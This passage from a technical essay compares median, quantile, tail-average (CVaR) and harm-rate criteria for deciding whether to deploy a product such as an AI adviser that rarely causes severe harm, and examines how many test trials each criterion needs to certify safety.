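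A lower quantile can reflect the harm, but it still doesn't weigh the victim's loss against everyone else's gains. At the 0.1% level, the quantile in the example is $-L$, so the company withholds the adviser. It would do the same if the victim lost only a penny and everyone else gained 1. At the 0.11% level, the quantile is back at +1, and the company ignores the victim's loss, however large. Qi and colleagues mention this sensitivity to tiny changes in the level as a drawback of quantiles when outcomes are discrete. To choose the level well, the company would also have to know in advance how rare the harm is, which is often what it is trying to find out.

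Risk analysts have a similar idea, the *de minimis* principle, which permits people to ignore a risk if it is small enough. On one version, they may ignore any risk whose probability falls below a threshold, however severe the harm. A fixed quantile has much the same effect. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* recounts an objection to such thresholds, in which an analyst ranks paints for a playground by their health risks. Two paints are identical except that one raises the risk of cancer by a probability below the threshold. Under the principle, the paints are equally good, although one of them is never worse and sometimes better. Without a tie-breaker, they would also be equal on the 5% quantile.

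### Averaging the tail

The 5% CVaR is the average outcome of the worst-off 50 users, who are the victim and 49 of the people who gained 1:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05} = \frac{49 - L}{50} = 0.98 - 0.02L .$$

The victim is one of 50 people in this average rather than one of 1,000, so the loss has 20 times its weight in the mean. In general, if a share $q$ of users lose $L$, the rest gain 1, and the level $\alpha$ is at least $q$, then victims make up a share $q/\alpha$ of the tail. Therefore

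$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = 1 - \frac{q\,(1+L)}{\alpha},$$

which is negative once $L$ exceeds $\alpha/q - 1$. The mean is the case $\alpha = 1$.

Qi and colleagues motivate CVaR with counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The normal range is 500 to 1,500, so a doctor may regard counts of 600 and 800 as equally good, but a count of 50 is much worse than one of 400. If both low counts lie below the 25% quantile, that quantile does not distinguish between them, but a tail average does.

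CVaR also has a second interpretation, which makes the factor of 20 easier to judge. Qi and colleagues prove that it equals the lowest mean that can result from reweighting the population within limits:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Y) = \inf\left\{\mathbb{E}[VY] : \mathbb{E}[V] = 1,\; 0 \le V \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right\}.$$

Here $V$ is the factor by which an imagined opponent multiplies each person's share of the population. At the 5% level, no factor may exceed 20. The opponent lowers the mean most by making victims 20 times as common, which raises their share from 0.1% to 2%. The mean is then $0.98 \times 1 - 0.02L$, which is the formula above. A company that requires a positive 5% CVaR therefore requires a positive mean even if its real users include 20 times as many victims as its test users did. This precaution is sensible for an AI product whose testers may be unlike the public. In all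 their numerical studies, however, Qi and colleagues set the level at 50%, which allows only a doubling. In the running example, that lowers the break-even loss from 999 under the ordinary mean to 499.

### What the level of a tail average commits one to

CVaR can still be positive despite a severe harm if the harm is rare enough. If one user in a million is harmed and every other user gains 1, the loss must exceed 999,999 before the mean is negative and 49,999 before the 5% CVaR is. A tail average at any fixed level lowers the required loss by only a roughly fixed factor, here about 20.

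To get this factor, the company must disregard every gain outside the tail. Suppose that $L = 50$ and that 950 of the users who gained 1 now gain a million each. The outcomes of the worst-off 50 users don't change, so the 5% CVaR is still −0.02 and the company still withholds the adviser. Anyone who finds that absurd can choose a higher level or combine CVaR with the mean, but must then decide how much weight to give each.

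CVaR is an ordinary average of the outcomes inside the tail. One user losing 2,000 while 49 gain 1 has the same 5% CVaR as 50 users each losing 39.02. Under the Pigou-Dalton principle in economics, a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it leaves their ranking unchanged. Fan, Qi and Xu (2025) point out in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* that a tail average satisfies this principle only for transfers across the boundary of the tail. If somebody just inside the tail gave up 10 to reduce the 2,000 loss by 10, the CVaR would not change.

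They compare it with a family of "equality-minded" criteria, which do satisfy the principle and whose weights decline steadily from the worst-off person to the best-off. The best known is the standard Gini criterion, which gives the outcome at rank $t$ the weight $2(1-t)$, where $t$ runs from 0 for the worst-off to 1 for the best-off. Its largest weight is only 2, so it does little about a rare disaster even though it favours equality throughout the population. In the running example, its break-even loss is about 499, the same as for the 50% CVaR.

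Fan and colleagues say that the level should depend on the problem and on knowledge of the field. At a level of 100%, their criterion is the mean. As the level approaches zero, the criterion approaches the worst possible outcome, and they link this end of the range to John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the least advantaged. In the running example, every level of 0.1% or below gives $-L$, so any loss, even a penny, again rules the adviser out. A lower level also leaves fewer observations for estimating the average.

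### Whose tail is it?

In the definition of CVaR used so far, the worst-off 5% are the worst-off within a subgroup. Fan and colleagues instead pool the whole population under a policy and average over its worst-off share $\alpha$. They call the result α-expected welfare:

$$W_\alpha(d) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha Q_t(Y^d)\,dt .$$

Qi and colleagues' criterion pools people in the same way. Pooling can matter only when there is more than one subgroup. A policy can then change which people belong to the worst-off share, so the decision for one subgroup may depend on outcomes in the others. Liu and Kennedy criticise the marginal median for the same dependence.

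Suppose the 1,000 potential users of the adviser share a population with 1,000 people who will never use it, and 100 of those non-users are at −1,000 because of an unrelated misfortune. These 100 people are the worst-off 5% of the population. If the adviser's victim loses 500, the victim is still better off than any of them, and $W_{0.05}$ is −1,000 whether or not the company deploys the adviser. The 5% CVaR among the users alone is −9.02, so a company that applied the measure only to its users would withhold the adviser. If the victim loses 2,000 instead, the victim replaces one of the 100 in the worst-off 5%, and $W_{0.05}$ falls to −1,010.

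A government deciding how to spend a welfare budget might well want to focus on the 100 people at −1,000. But a company deciding whether its product is safe has little reason to ignore a loss of 500 because strangers are worse off. The within-subgroup version seems better suited to judging product safety, but it can fail in a similar way if many people in the subgroup would have been badly off without the product.

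### A scale that stops too early

The calculations so far assume that the company can record the full loss of 2,000, but real outcome scales often have a floor. If the worst score on the form is −10, the company records the victim's loss as 10, however large it really was, and the table's first column applies. The mean is then 0.989 and the 5% CVaR is 0.78, so the company deploys the adviser under either criterion, even though the adviser may have ruined someone.

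If $-B$ is the lowest possible score, a loss can make the CVaR negative only if

$$B > \frac{\alpha}{q} - 1 .$$

For a one-in-1,000 harm to lead to the adviser's rejection, the scale must extend below −999 under the mean and below −49 under the 5% CVaR. A company whose scale stops at −10 could instead use the 1% CVaR, which is −0.1, and reject the adviser. But the recorded loss would still be 10, so the company would make the same decision whether the real loss was 10 or much larger.

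Star ratings are an extreme case. Suppose people without the adviser would give their situation 3 stars, those who gain from it give 4, and those it ruins give 1, the lowest rating available. The average rating falls below 3 only if the adviser ruins more than a third of its users. Averaging these ratings treats a ruined life as twice as important as a modest gain, although no analyst chose that weighting.

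Statisticians often assume bounded outcomes for mathematical convenience. Qi and colleagues do so throughout, and Fan and colleagues do so for their confidence intervals. The bound can be arbitrarily large, and the assumption is harmless as long as the bound lies beyond the worst possible outcome. A questionnaire or grading rubric creates a problem when its lowest category includes both a lost afternoon and a death. No choice of average can then distinguish the two, so anyone who relies on a mean or a CVaR should first check what the lowest category covers.

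### When every distribution improves and half the people lose

The median can rise while most people lose, and the mean, the other quantiles and CVaR don't track how each person's outcome changes either. For example, 100 people would have outcomes of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 without an action. The action reverses their ranking and adds 0.5 to the outcome at each rank, so the person who would have had 100 gets 1.5, and the person who would have had 1 gets 100.5. The mean, the median, every other quantile and the CVaR at every level rise by 0.5, but 50 people are worse off, one of them by 98.5.

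*Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare* (Cui and Han, 2023) therefore proposes using a quantile of the individual changes, $Y^1 - Y^0$, within each subgroup. Requiring the 5% quantile of the changes to be at least 0 means that no more than about 5% of the subgroup may lose from the action. At the 50% level, the rule amounts to a majority vote in which people vote for the action if they gain from it. Cui and Han call a decision-maker with a low level prudent and one with a high level negligent. They argue that Liu and Kennedy's comparison, between a quantile of $Y^1$ and the same quantile of $Y^0$, has no such interpretation, because different people may be at that quantile with and without the action. The reversed ranking shows how much the two criteria can differ.

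The quantile of the changes depends on both potential outcomes of the same person, so data usually give only a range for it. Cui and Han choose the action with the smaller worst-case regret. If the 5% quantile of the changes could be anywhere from −30 to +10, the worst-case regret is 30 for acting and 10 for not acting, so they would not act. Their criterion still relies on a quantile, so a company that used it at the 5% level would deploy the adviser at any $L$.

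One can average the tail of the changes instead. *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022) studies the CVaR of $Y^1 - Y^0$, the average effect among the people an action affects worst. This is close to what a safety team would most like to know, but data do not identify it either. Kallus notes that if one knows only the average effect in each subgroup, the CVaR of those averages is an upper bound on the CVaR of the changes, and there is no lower bound. With a single subgroup, the upper bound is the mean effect. In the running example with $L = 500$, that bound is +0.499, while the true CVaR at the 5% level is −9.02.

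### Putting a limit on the harm rate

A more direct approach is to cap the treatment harm rate, as Jin and Egami do. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (Wu, Jiang and Luo, 2025) derives the policy with the highest mean outcome under such a cap, where each outcome is either 1 (good) or 0 (bad). In the paper's example, a drug helps 80% of one group of patients and harms the other 20%. In a second group, it helps 60% and has no effect on the rest. The mean effect is 0.6 in both groups, so the mean rule does not distinguish between them.

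Let $h(x) = \mathbb{P}(Y^0 = 1, Y^1 = 0 \mid X = x)$ be the harm rate in a subgroup and $\Delta(x) = \mu_1(x) - \mu_0(x)$ its mean effect. The task is to choose a policy $d$ that maximises $\mathbb{E}[d(X)\Delta(X)]$ subject to $\mathbb{E}[d(X)h(X)] \le \lambda$. One can think of $\lambda$ as a budget. Treating a subgroup earns $\Delta(x)$ per person and spends $h(x)$, so a sensible planner begins with the subgroups that earn the most per unit of harm and stops when the budget runs out. This gives the rule

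$$d^*(x) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \Delta(x) > \beta\, h(x),$$

where $\beta \ge 0$ is the ratio of earnings to harm at which the planner stops. To see that no permitted policy $d$ does better, suppose that $d^*$ spends exactly $\lambda$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[d\Delta] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[d(\Delta - \beta h)] + \beta\lambda \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[d^*(\Delta - \beta h)] + \beta\lambda \;=\; \mathbb{E}[d^*\Delta].$$

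The first inequality holds because the harm rate under $d$ is at most $\lambda$, and the second because $d^*$ acts exactly where $\Delta - \beta h$ is positive. If the ordinary mean rule already keeps the harm rate within $\lambda$, $\beta$ is 0 and the cap has no effect.

Suppose the two groups in the drug example are the same size and the cap is 5%. Treating the first group would harm 10% of the population, so under the rule only the second group gets the drug. With a cap of 10%, both groups get it.

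The mean effect $\Delta$ equals the share helped minus the share harmed, $h$, so the condition $\Delta > \beta h$ means that the share helped must exceed $1+\beta$ times the share harmed. For a given population, capping the harm rate is equivalent to counting each harmed person $1+\beta$ times, which is why Wu and colleagues call $\beta$ a risk-aversion factor. The cap applies to the population as a whole, so it can permit a high harm rate within a subgroup. Suppose that an action harms 40% of a subgroup and helps the other 60%, and that the subgroup is a tenth of the population. Treating the subgroup harms 4% of the population, which a 5% cap permits if nobody else is at risk.

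Like Jin and Egami's cap, this one does not depend on severity. In the running example, a company with a 5% cap deploys the adviser at any $L$, and a company with a 0.05% cap withholds it even if the victim loses only a penny. A cap on the share of people who lose more than a stated amount would be better. Kallus extends the theory to rates of this kind, which need outcomes with more than two values. With the amount set at 100, a loss of 10 would not count, but losses of 500 and two million would still count equally.

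### How much the data can say about a harm rate

The harm rate depends on pairs of outcomes that nobody observes together, but data do limit it. The people an action harms must be among those who would have done well without it, a share $\mu_0(x)$ of the subgroup. They must also be among those who do badly with it, a share $1-\mu_1(x)$. So the harm rate is at most the smaller of these two shares. And if fewer people do well with the action than without it, the action must have harmed at least the difference. Averaging over subgroups gives

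$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\,\mu_0(X)-\mu_1(X)\}\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(Y^1<Y^0) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\mu_0(X),\,1-\mu_1(X)\}\big].$$

Kallus proves that these bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions.

Wu and colleagues mention a trial of the drug Xigris in 1,690 patients with severe sepsis. In the control group 31% died within 28 days, and the drug lowered mortality by 6 percentage points. Ignoring covariates, the survival rates are $\mu_0 = 0.69$ and $\mu_1 = 0.75$, so the harm rate lies between 0 and 25%. At the extremes, the drug either saved 6% of patients and killed nobody, or saved 31% and killed 25%.

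Covariates that predict outcomes narrow the range, because the smaller of the two shares is then small in most subgroups. According to *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025), dividing people into just two cells is enough to attain either bound. For the lower bound, one cell contains everyone for whom the action is harmful on average, given their covariates, and the other contains everyone else. It is difficult to know who belongs in which cell.

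Assumptions can narrow the range further. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $Y^0$ and $Y^1$ within a subgroup, the harm rate is

$$h = \mu_0(1-\mu_1) - \rho\sqrt{\mu_0(1-\mu_0)\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)} .$$

For Xigris, the harm rate is about $0.173 - 0.200\rho$. Robust patients probably do better both with and without the drug, so $\rho$ is unlikely to be negative. If it isn't, the harm rate is at most about 17%. If experts were also confident that $\rho$ is no greater than 0.5, the harm rate would be at least 7%, even though the drug reduces deaths on average. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) draws attention to this combination of a positive average effect and a harm rate that must be above zero. Both bounds depend on judgements about $\rho$ that the data cannot check.

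A cautious company could apply its cap to the upper bound, one of the strategies that Wu, Jiang and Luo propose. If 96% of users stay solvent with an adviser, compared with 95% without it, the upper bound is 4%, so the adviser fails a 1% cap even if it never harmed anyone. To pass, it would have to cut its users' insolvency rate to about 1%. Applied this way, a low cap on harm is in effect a cap on all bad outcomes, whatever their cause. It is useful when bad outcomes are very rare without the product, but nearly useless when they are common, as deaths are among sepsis patients.

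*Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026), a tutorial, shows how a limit on the harm rate can be too strict for the available information. It searches simulated data for a treatment threshold that keeps the harm rate within 10%, and finds none in any of three scenarios. Even where responses to treatment differ most between patients, which should make it easiest to select whom to treat, the best attainable point has a harm rate of around 40%. Treating nobody would satisfy any limit on harm, but the tutorial's procedure requires the policy to deliver some benefit, so it reports that point instead. A company that deploys the least harmful policy it can find after every policy has failed its limit is not really applying the limit.

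### One user or the whole deployment

The table describes one user's prospects or, equivalently, the spread of outcomes across many users. As in the argument from accumulation, a rare harm can lower the median of a whole deployment's total without affecting any user's median. Suppose a million people use the adviser and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $L$. The median number of victims is 1,000, and in about 95% of cases the number is between 938 and 1,062. The median total is therefore $999{,}000 - 1{,}000L$, which, like the mean, is negative once $L$ exceeds 999.

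Tail criteria lose most of their extra strictness when the company applies them to such a total. In the worst 5% of possible results, the average number of victims is about 1,065, only slightly more than the expected 1,000. The 5% CVaR of the total becomes negative when the loss per victim exceeds about 940, whereas the average over the worst-off 5% of users becomes negative above 49. An executive who reports a positive "5% CVaR" could mean either calculation, though their thresholds differ by a factor of 19.

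Independence is a strong assumption for an AI system, because all its users may rely on the same model. Suppose instead that one release in ten contains a fault that harms 1% of users, and that the other nine harm nobody. Each user's chance of harm is still one in 1,000 and the expected number of victims is still 1,000, so the mean still breaks even at $L = 999$. But because most releases harm nobody, the median total is +1,000,000 at any $L$. The 5% CVaR of the total now covers only faulty releases, with about 10,000 victims each, and becomes negative when $L$ exceeds about 99.

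The correlation behind this change is about 0.009 between harm to one user and harm to another, which a company comparing pairs of users would probably never notice. Across a million users, it raises the standard deviation of the number of victims from 32 to 3,000. Cooke, Kousky and Joe (2010), in *Micro Correlations and Tail Dependence*, observed the same kind of amplification in US flood damage claims and called it elementary but seemingly underappreciated.

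In the extreme case, a single fault harms either everyone or no one, and it occurs with probability one in 1,000. The deployment as a whole then faces the same gamble as each user, multiplied by a million. The median and the 5% quantile of the total are both positive at any $L$, and the 5% CVaR of the total breaks even at $L = 49$, as it does for a single user. Summing over users makes the median reflect rare harm only to the extent that harms to different users occur independently.

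There is also a case for looking at totals when the risk to each person is negligible. If ten million people each independently have a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a product, each could sensibly disregard the risk, but somebody will almost certainly die. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a rule of ignoring risks below some threshold either leads people to ignore things they should not, such as the sure death of a person, or is unusable by ordinary people with limited information.

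Regulators of industrial hazards have long had to deal with both units. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, tells its inspectors to consider both individual risk, the risk to hypothetical people in the most exposed position, and societal risk, the risk of accidents that hurt many people at once. An AI company could likewise report one tail average across users within each subgroup and another across possible deployments. The first would reveal a fault that severely harms a few users in every release, and the second would reveal a fault that rarely occurs but affects thousands when it does.

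## What a finite sample can certify under each criterion

The comparisons so far assume that the company knows how every user fares. Before a launch it has only a test, and a test can miss the harm altogether. Suppose now that the 1,000 users are typical of a much larger public, in which each person who tries the adviser independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $L$ and otherwise gains 1. One such person's outcome is a trial. If the chance of harm is $q$, the probability that $n$ trials contain no harm is $(1-q)^n$, and with $q = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$ this is

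$$0.999^{1{,}000} \approx 0.37 .$$

In 37% of tests of this size, every outcome is +1. The sample mean and the sample CVaR at every level are then +1, so a company that uses a demanding criterion gets the same number as one that uses the median.

The standard error of the mean, the usual measure of uncertainty, does not reveal the risk either. It is the sample's standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so it is 0 when all the outcomes are identical. The textbook 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, then runs from +1 to +1, although the true mean at $L = 2{,}000$ is −1.001. Over many repeated tests, the interval contains the true mean only about 63% of the time.

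### The rule of three

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the company needs $(1-q)^n \le 0.05$. Taking logarithms, and using $\ln(1-q) \approx -q$ for small $q$, gives

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{q},$$

or about 3,000 trials for a one-in-1,000 harm. Read in the other direction, the same formula is the rule of three. If $n$ trials show no harm, then $3/n$ is an upper 95% confidence limit on the harm rate, because a higher rate would have produced a clean test less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting zero deaths or even zero complications in their series of endoscopic operations.

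*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to eight suites of prompts that try to elicit harmful outputs from AI models. If the true harm rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a clean result below 5%, and seven of the eight suites are large enough. If the rate is 0.1%, 2,995 prompts are needed, but the largest suite has 2,100. A clean result on that suite still gives an upper limit of 0.14%, or one in 701, on the harm rate.

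These figures assume independent trials. Asking a model the same 100 questions 30 times each produces 3,000 responses, but if the harm depends entirely on the question, the chance of finding it is about 10% rather than 95%. The figures also assume that a tester can recognise harm when it occurs. If 1% of people suffered the same loss without the adviser and 1.1% with it, the company would need a control group and about 163,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

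Seeing one case of harm may not be enough to reach the right decision. In 3,000 trials with $L = 2{,}000$, the sample mean is still +0.33 if one user is harmed, and it becomes negative only if a second is harmed. A company that relies on the sample mean therefore deploys the adviser after 20% of such tests. With 8,000 trials, it does so after about 4%.

The upper limit can also mislead by making a new system look riskier than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% limits, meant as a precaution, may backfire when used in later decision calculations. Suppose an old adviser has a known harm rate of 0.2% and a new one has completed 1,000 trials without causing harm. The upper limit on the new one's harm rate is 0.3%, so a company that compares the two figures keeps the old adviser, though the new one may well be safer. The article recommends combining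 the data with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what people already know about the risk.

It also points out that priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting decisions. After 1,000 clean trials, a uniform prior gives an expected harm rate of about 0.1%, and the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about 0.05%. At $L = 1{,}500$ the expected outcome is −0.50 under the first and +0.25 under the second, so with so few events the company's choice of prior can determine its decision.

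### How precisely one can estimate each value

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate, but at very different speeds for the two criteria. Liu and Kennedy derive an efficiency bound for the ACME and set it beside the known bound for the mean. An efficiency bound is, roughly, the lowest variance that any estimator can guarantee in large samples, multiplied by $n$. For a policy $d$ the two bounds are

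$$V_{\text{ACME}} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{4\,\pi_d(X)\,f_d(X)^2}\right] + \mathrm{Var}\big(m_d(X)\big), \qquad V_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\sigma_d^2(X)}{\pi_d(X)}\right] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mu_d(X)\big).$$

Here $\pi_d(X)$ is the probability that a person in the data received the action the policy assigns to them, $f_d(X)$ is the density of outcomes at their subgroup's median, and $\sigma_d^2(X)$ is the variance of outcomes in their subgroup. The last term in each bound reflects differences between subgroups. The density matters because a sample median is usually off by a few places in the ranking, which changes its value little where outcomes are close together.

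The running example has one subgroup, so the last terms are 0. If everyone in the test uses the adviser, $\pi_d = 1$. At $L = 2{,}000$ the standard deviation is about 63, so with 1,000 trials the standard error is $63/\sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 2$, while the mean is −1. About 16,000 trials would reduce the standard error to 0.5.

The bound for the median requires a density, which the example lacks because 999 users in 1,000 have exactly the same outcome. Suppose instead that the unharmed users' gains follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The density at the median is then about 0.40, and the standard error of the median is

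$$\frac{1}{2 \times 0.40 \times \sqrt{1{,}000}} \approx 0.04 .$$

The mean needs about 2,500 times as many trials as the median to reach the same precision. If $L$ were two million, the mean's standard error would be about 2,000, and the median's would still be 0.04.

Liu and Kennedy count this as an advantage of the ACME, because heavy tails can severely affect the mean's bound while the ACME's bound stays small. In the running example, though, the median is precise because it leaves out the victims, whose losses account for nearly all of the variance and make the mean imprecise.

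The median is sometimes harder to estimate than the mean. If half of a subgroup has outcomes near 0 and the other half near 10, hardly anyone is near the median, and replacing a few people in the sample can move the sample median from one cluster to the other. Liu and Kennedy exclude such cases by assuming that the density at the median stays above some positive number.

### An interval for the median from ranks alone

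An efficiency bound describes large samples. For the median of a single group, there is also a confidence interval that is valid at any sample size and for any distribution of outcomes. Medarametla and Candès (2021), in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference*, describe the standard method:

1. Put the outcomes in order, $Y_{(1)} \le Y_{(2)} \le \dots \le Y_{(n)}$.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which $n$ tosses of a fair coin give fewer than $k$ heads with a probability of at most 2.5%.
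3. Report the interval from $Y_{(k)}$ to $Y_{(n+1-k)}$.

Let $m$ be the true median. Each outcome has at least a 50% chance of being at or below $m$, so the chance that $k$ or more outcomes are at or below $m$ is at least the chance of getting $k$ or more heads, which is at least 97.5%. When $k$ or more outcomes are at or below $m$, so is $Y_{(k)}$. The same argument from the top of the ranking gives the upper end, and both bounds hold together with a probability of at least 95%. The argument doesn't depend on how far any outcome is from the median.

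With 1,000 trials, $k$ is 469, and the interval runs from the 469th outcome to the 532nd. In a test of the adviser, both of these outcomes are +1, and they would still be +1 if 468 of the 1,000 testers had lost everything they owned.

If the company only wants to certify that the median is above 0, five trials are enough, provided all five outcomes are positive. If the median were 0 or lower, each outcome would have at most a 50% chance of being positive, so the chance of five positive outcomes would be at most $1/32$, or about 3%. The adviser passes this test 99.5% of the time.

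### Why the mean has no such interval

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that nothing comparable is possible for a mean without limiting the distributions under consideration. Suppose 1,000 trials of an adviser all give +1, and an analyst's method concludes with 95% confidence that the mean is at least 0.9. If one user in 100,000 actually loses a million, the mean is about −9. But 99% of tests with 1,000 trials contain no such user, so the method gives the wrong answer in 99% of tests. Lowering the limit from 0.9 to −100 doesn't help, because a loss of 20 million would put the mean below that too.

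Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a general version of the argument. Take any distribution $P$ and any number $y$. Alter $P$ slightly, so that with a small probability $\varepsilon$ the outcome is an extreme value, chosen to make the new mean exactly $y$. With a probability of at least $1 - n\varepsilon$, a sample of $n$ outcomes contains no extreme value and looks like a sample from $P$. A valid 95% interval $C$ must include $y$ in at least 95% of samples from the altered distribution. Therefore

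$$\mathbb{P}_P(y \in C) \;\ge\; 0.95 - n\varepsilon .$$

We can make $\varepsilon$ as small as we like by making the extreme value large enough, so $C$ must include $y$ at least 95% of the time even under $P$. Since $y$ was arbitrary, this holds for every number, so the interval's average length is infinite.

The same problem affects tests that certify products. If a test has at most a 5% chance of certifying a product whose mean is 0, whatever the distribution, then it also has at most a 5% chance of certifying an excellent product. Assuming a finite variance does not help unless an upper bound on it is also known.

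Every way around Bahadur and Savage's result limits the tail somehow. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) explains that existing methods assume bounded outcomes, a controlled variance or conditions on the tail, while its own tests require only that outcomes cannot be negative. *Can we have it all?* (2025) restricts the moments, which are averages of powers of the outcome, and notes that this is necessary to avoid the result. A company with a clean test cannot check such assumptions against its data, since the data contain no outcomes from the tail. It needs other grounds for them, such as a cap on how much money the adviser can move.

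A known worst loss is enough. If $n$ trials all give +1, then with 95% confidence at most a share $3/n$ of users do worse than +1. If nobody can lose more than $B$, the mean is at least

$$1 - \frac{3\,(B+1)}{n},$$

which is positive once $n$ exceeds $3(B+1)$. For $B = 2{,}000$ that is about 6,000 clean trials, and for $B$ of two million it is about six million.

Medarametla and Candès take the impossibility result as a reason to study medians, since a median can be inferred without worrying about hidden parts of the distribution. That is sensible for a statistician who wants a measure of the centre, but a safety team is worried about those hidden parts. The median is easy to certify because its value is compatible with any tail, so certifying it gives no information about the tail.

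### Low quantiles and tail averages

The argument about five positive outcomes also works for lower quantiles, with a different probability. If the quantile at level $\tau$ were 0 or lower, each trial would have a probability of at least $\tau$ of an outcome at or below 0, so the probability of $n$ positive outcomes in a row would be at most $(1-\tau)^n$. This bound falls below 5% at about $n = 3/\tau$. The table gives the number of trials, all with outcome +1, needed to certify a positive value at 95% confidence, and the chance that the adviser from the running example would produce that result.

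| Criterion | Clean trials needed | Assumption about the tail | Chance that the adviser passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 | none | 99.5% |
| 5% quantile | 59 | none | 94% |
| 1% quantile | 299 | none | 74% |
| 0.1% quantile | 2,995 | none | 5% |
| Mean | about 6,000 | no loss above 2,000 | 0.2% |
| 5% CVaR | about 120,000 | no loss above 2,000 | practically 0 |

The 5% CVaR needs 20 times as many trials as the mean because it gives each victim 20 times the weight. The same factor affects estimates from tests in which harm occurs. To estimate CVaR at level $\alpha$ from $n$ trials, one averages the worst $\alpha n$ outcomes, so with 1,000 trials the estimate uses 50 observations for the 5% CVaR and ten for the 1% CVaR. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves an error bound for outcomes between 0 and 1 that has $\alpha n$ in place of the $n$ in a bound for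 a mean.

Unbounded losses are worse. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume only that the average of the loss raised to the power $1+\lambda$ is finite, for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Their error bound is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)},$$

and they prove that no method can improve on this rate without stronger assumptions. At $\lambda = 1$, where the variance is finite, four times the data halves the error. At $\lambda = 1/2$ it takes eight times the data. They also show that a single observation can reverse a choice between options based on the sample CVaR, even when one option is clearly better in the population.

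In the running example, each additional victim among 1,000 testers lowers the sample 5% CVaR by about 40. The standard error of the sample CVaR is also about 40, compared with 2 for the sample mean. Even so, the CVaR leads to the right decision more often, because its true value of −39 is much further from 0 than the true mean of −1. In a test with 3,000 testers, one victim is enough to make the sample CVaR negative, so a company that uses it deploys the adviser in 5% of such tests, compared with 20% if it uses the sample mean.

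A company that wants a guarantee rather than an estimate again has to know the worst possible outcome. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) bounds CVaR by assuming that a share $\varepsilon$ of the population, equal to the possible sampling error, has the worst outcome. If $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, that share fills the whole tail, and the bound equals the worst outcome. With the standard formula for the sampling error, $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(20)/(2n)}$ at 95% confidence, the bound is no better than the worst outcome until $n$ reaches about 600 for the 5% CVaR and about 15,000 for the 1% CVaR. Evaluators of language models can sometimes use fewer trials by sampling dangerous cases more often or extrapolating from milder failures, but this requires further assumptions.

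### One test budget, many subgroups

A personalised policy needs an answer for each subgroup. Suppose the company can run 100,000 trials and divides them equally among the subgroups. In every subgroup the adviser harms one user in 1,000, with $L = 2{,}000$.

| Subgroups | Trials in each | Chance of seeing harm in a given subgroup | Standard error of its mean | Upper limit on its harm rate if its test is clean | The same limit with 95% confidence for all subgroups at once |
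|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | almost 100% | 0.2 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 63% | 2 | 0.3% | 0.76% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1% | 20 | 26% | 70% |

The last column is stricter because errors accumulate across subgroups. If 10,000 subgroups each had a 5% chance of wrongly receiving a certificate, about 500 would receive one. Ten positive outcomes are more than enough to certify the median for one subgroup by itself, but a guarantee that covers all 10,000 at once needs 18 in each. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 harm in any given subgroup, the company would need 300,000 trials in total for 100 subgroups and 30 million for 10,000.

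Subgroups are still useful when harm is concentrated. If all the victims belonged to one of the 100 subgroups, the harm rate there would be 10%, and its 1,000 trials would include about 100 victims. A report on the pooled data would give a harm rate of 0.1% and would not show where the harm occurs.

For bounded outcomes, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that valid intervals for $K$ subgroup means can have an average width that grows no faster than $\sqrt{K/n}$. A hundred times as many subgroups makes this limit ten times as wide. When a covariate is continuous, such as exact income, no two people may share the same value, and more data do not solve the problem. A valid interval for the conditional mean then has an average width of at least

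$$2\,(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\sigma_*^2}{b-a}$$

at any sample size, where $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level, $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible outcomes, and $\sigma_*^2$ is a lower limit on the variance within each subgroup. If the outcome is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise and everyone's risk is 0.1%, a 95% interval is on average at least 0.19 percentage points wide, nearly twice the rate it should measure.

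The conditional median loses much of its advantage with a finite sample. Medarametla and Candès prove that, with continuous covariates, an interval that contains the conditional median 95% of the time for every distribution must also contain the next person's own outcome at least 95% of the time. With one observation per covariate value, a smooth median surrounded by noise and a jagged median with no noise could produce the same data. Such an interval would be very wide for incomes, but for the adviser it could still run from +1 to +1, because 99.9% of users have that outcome.

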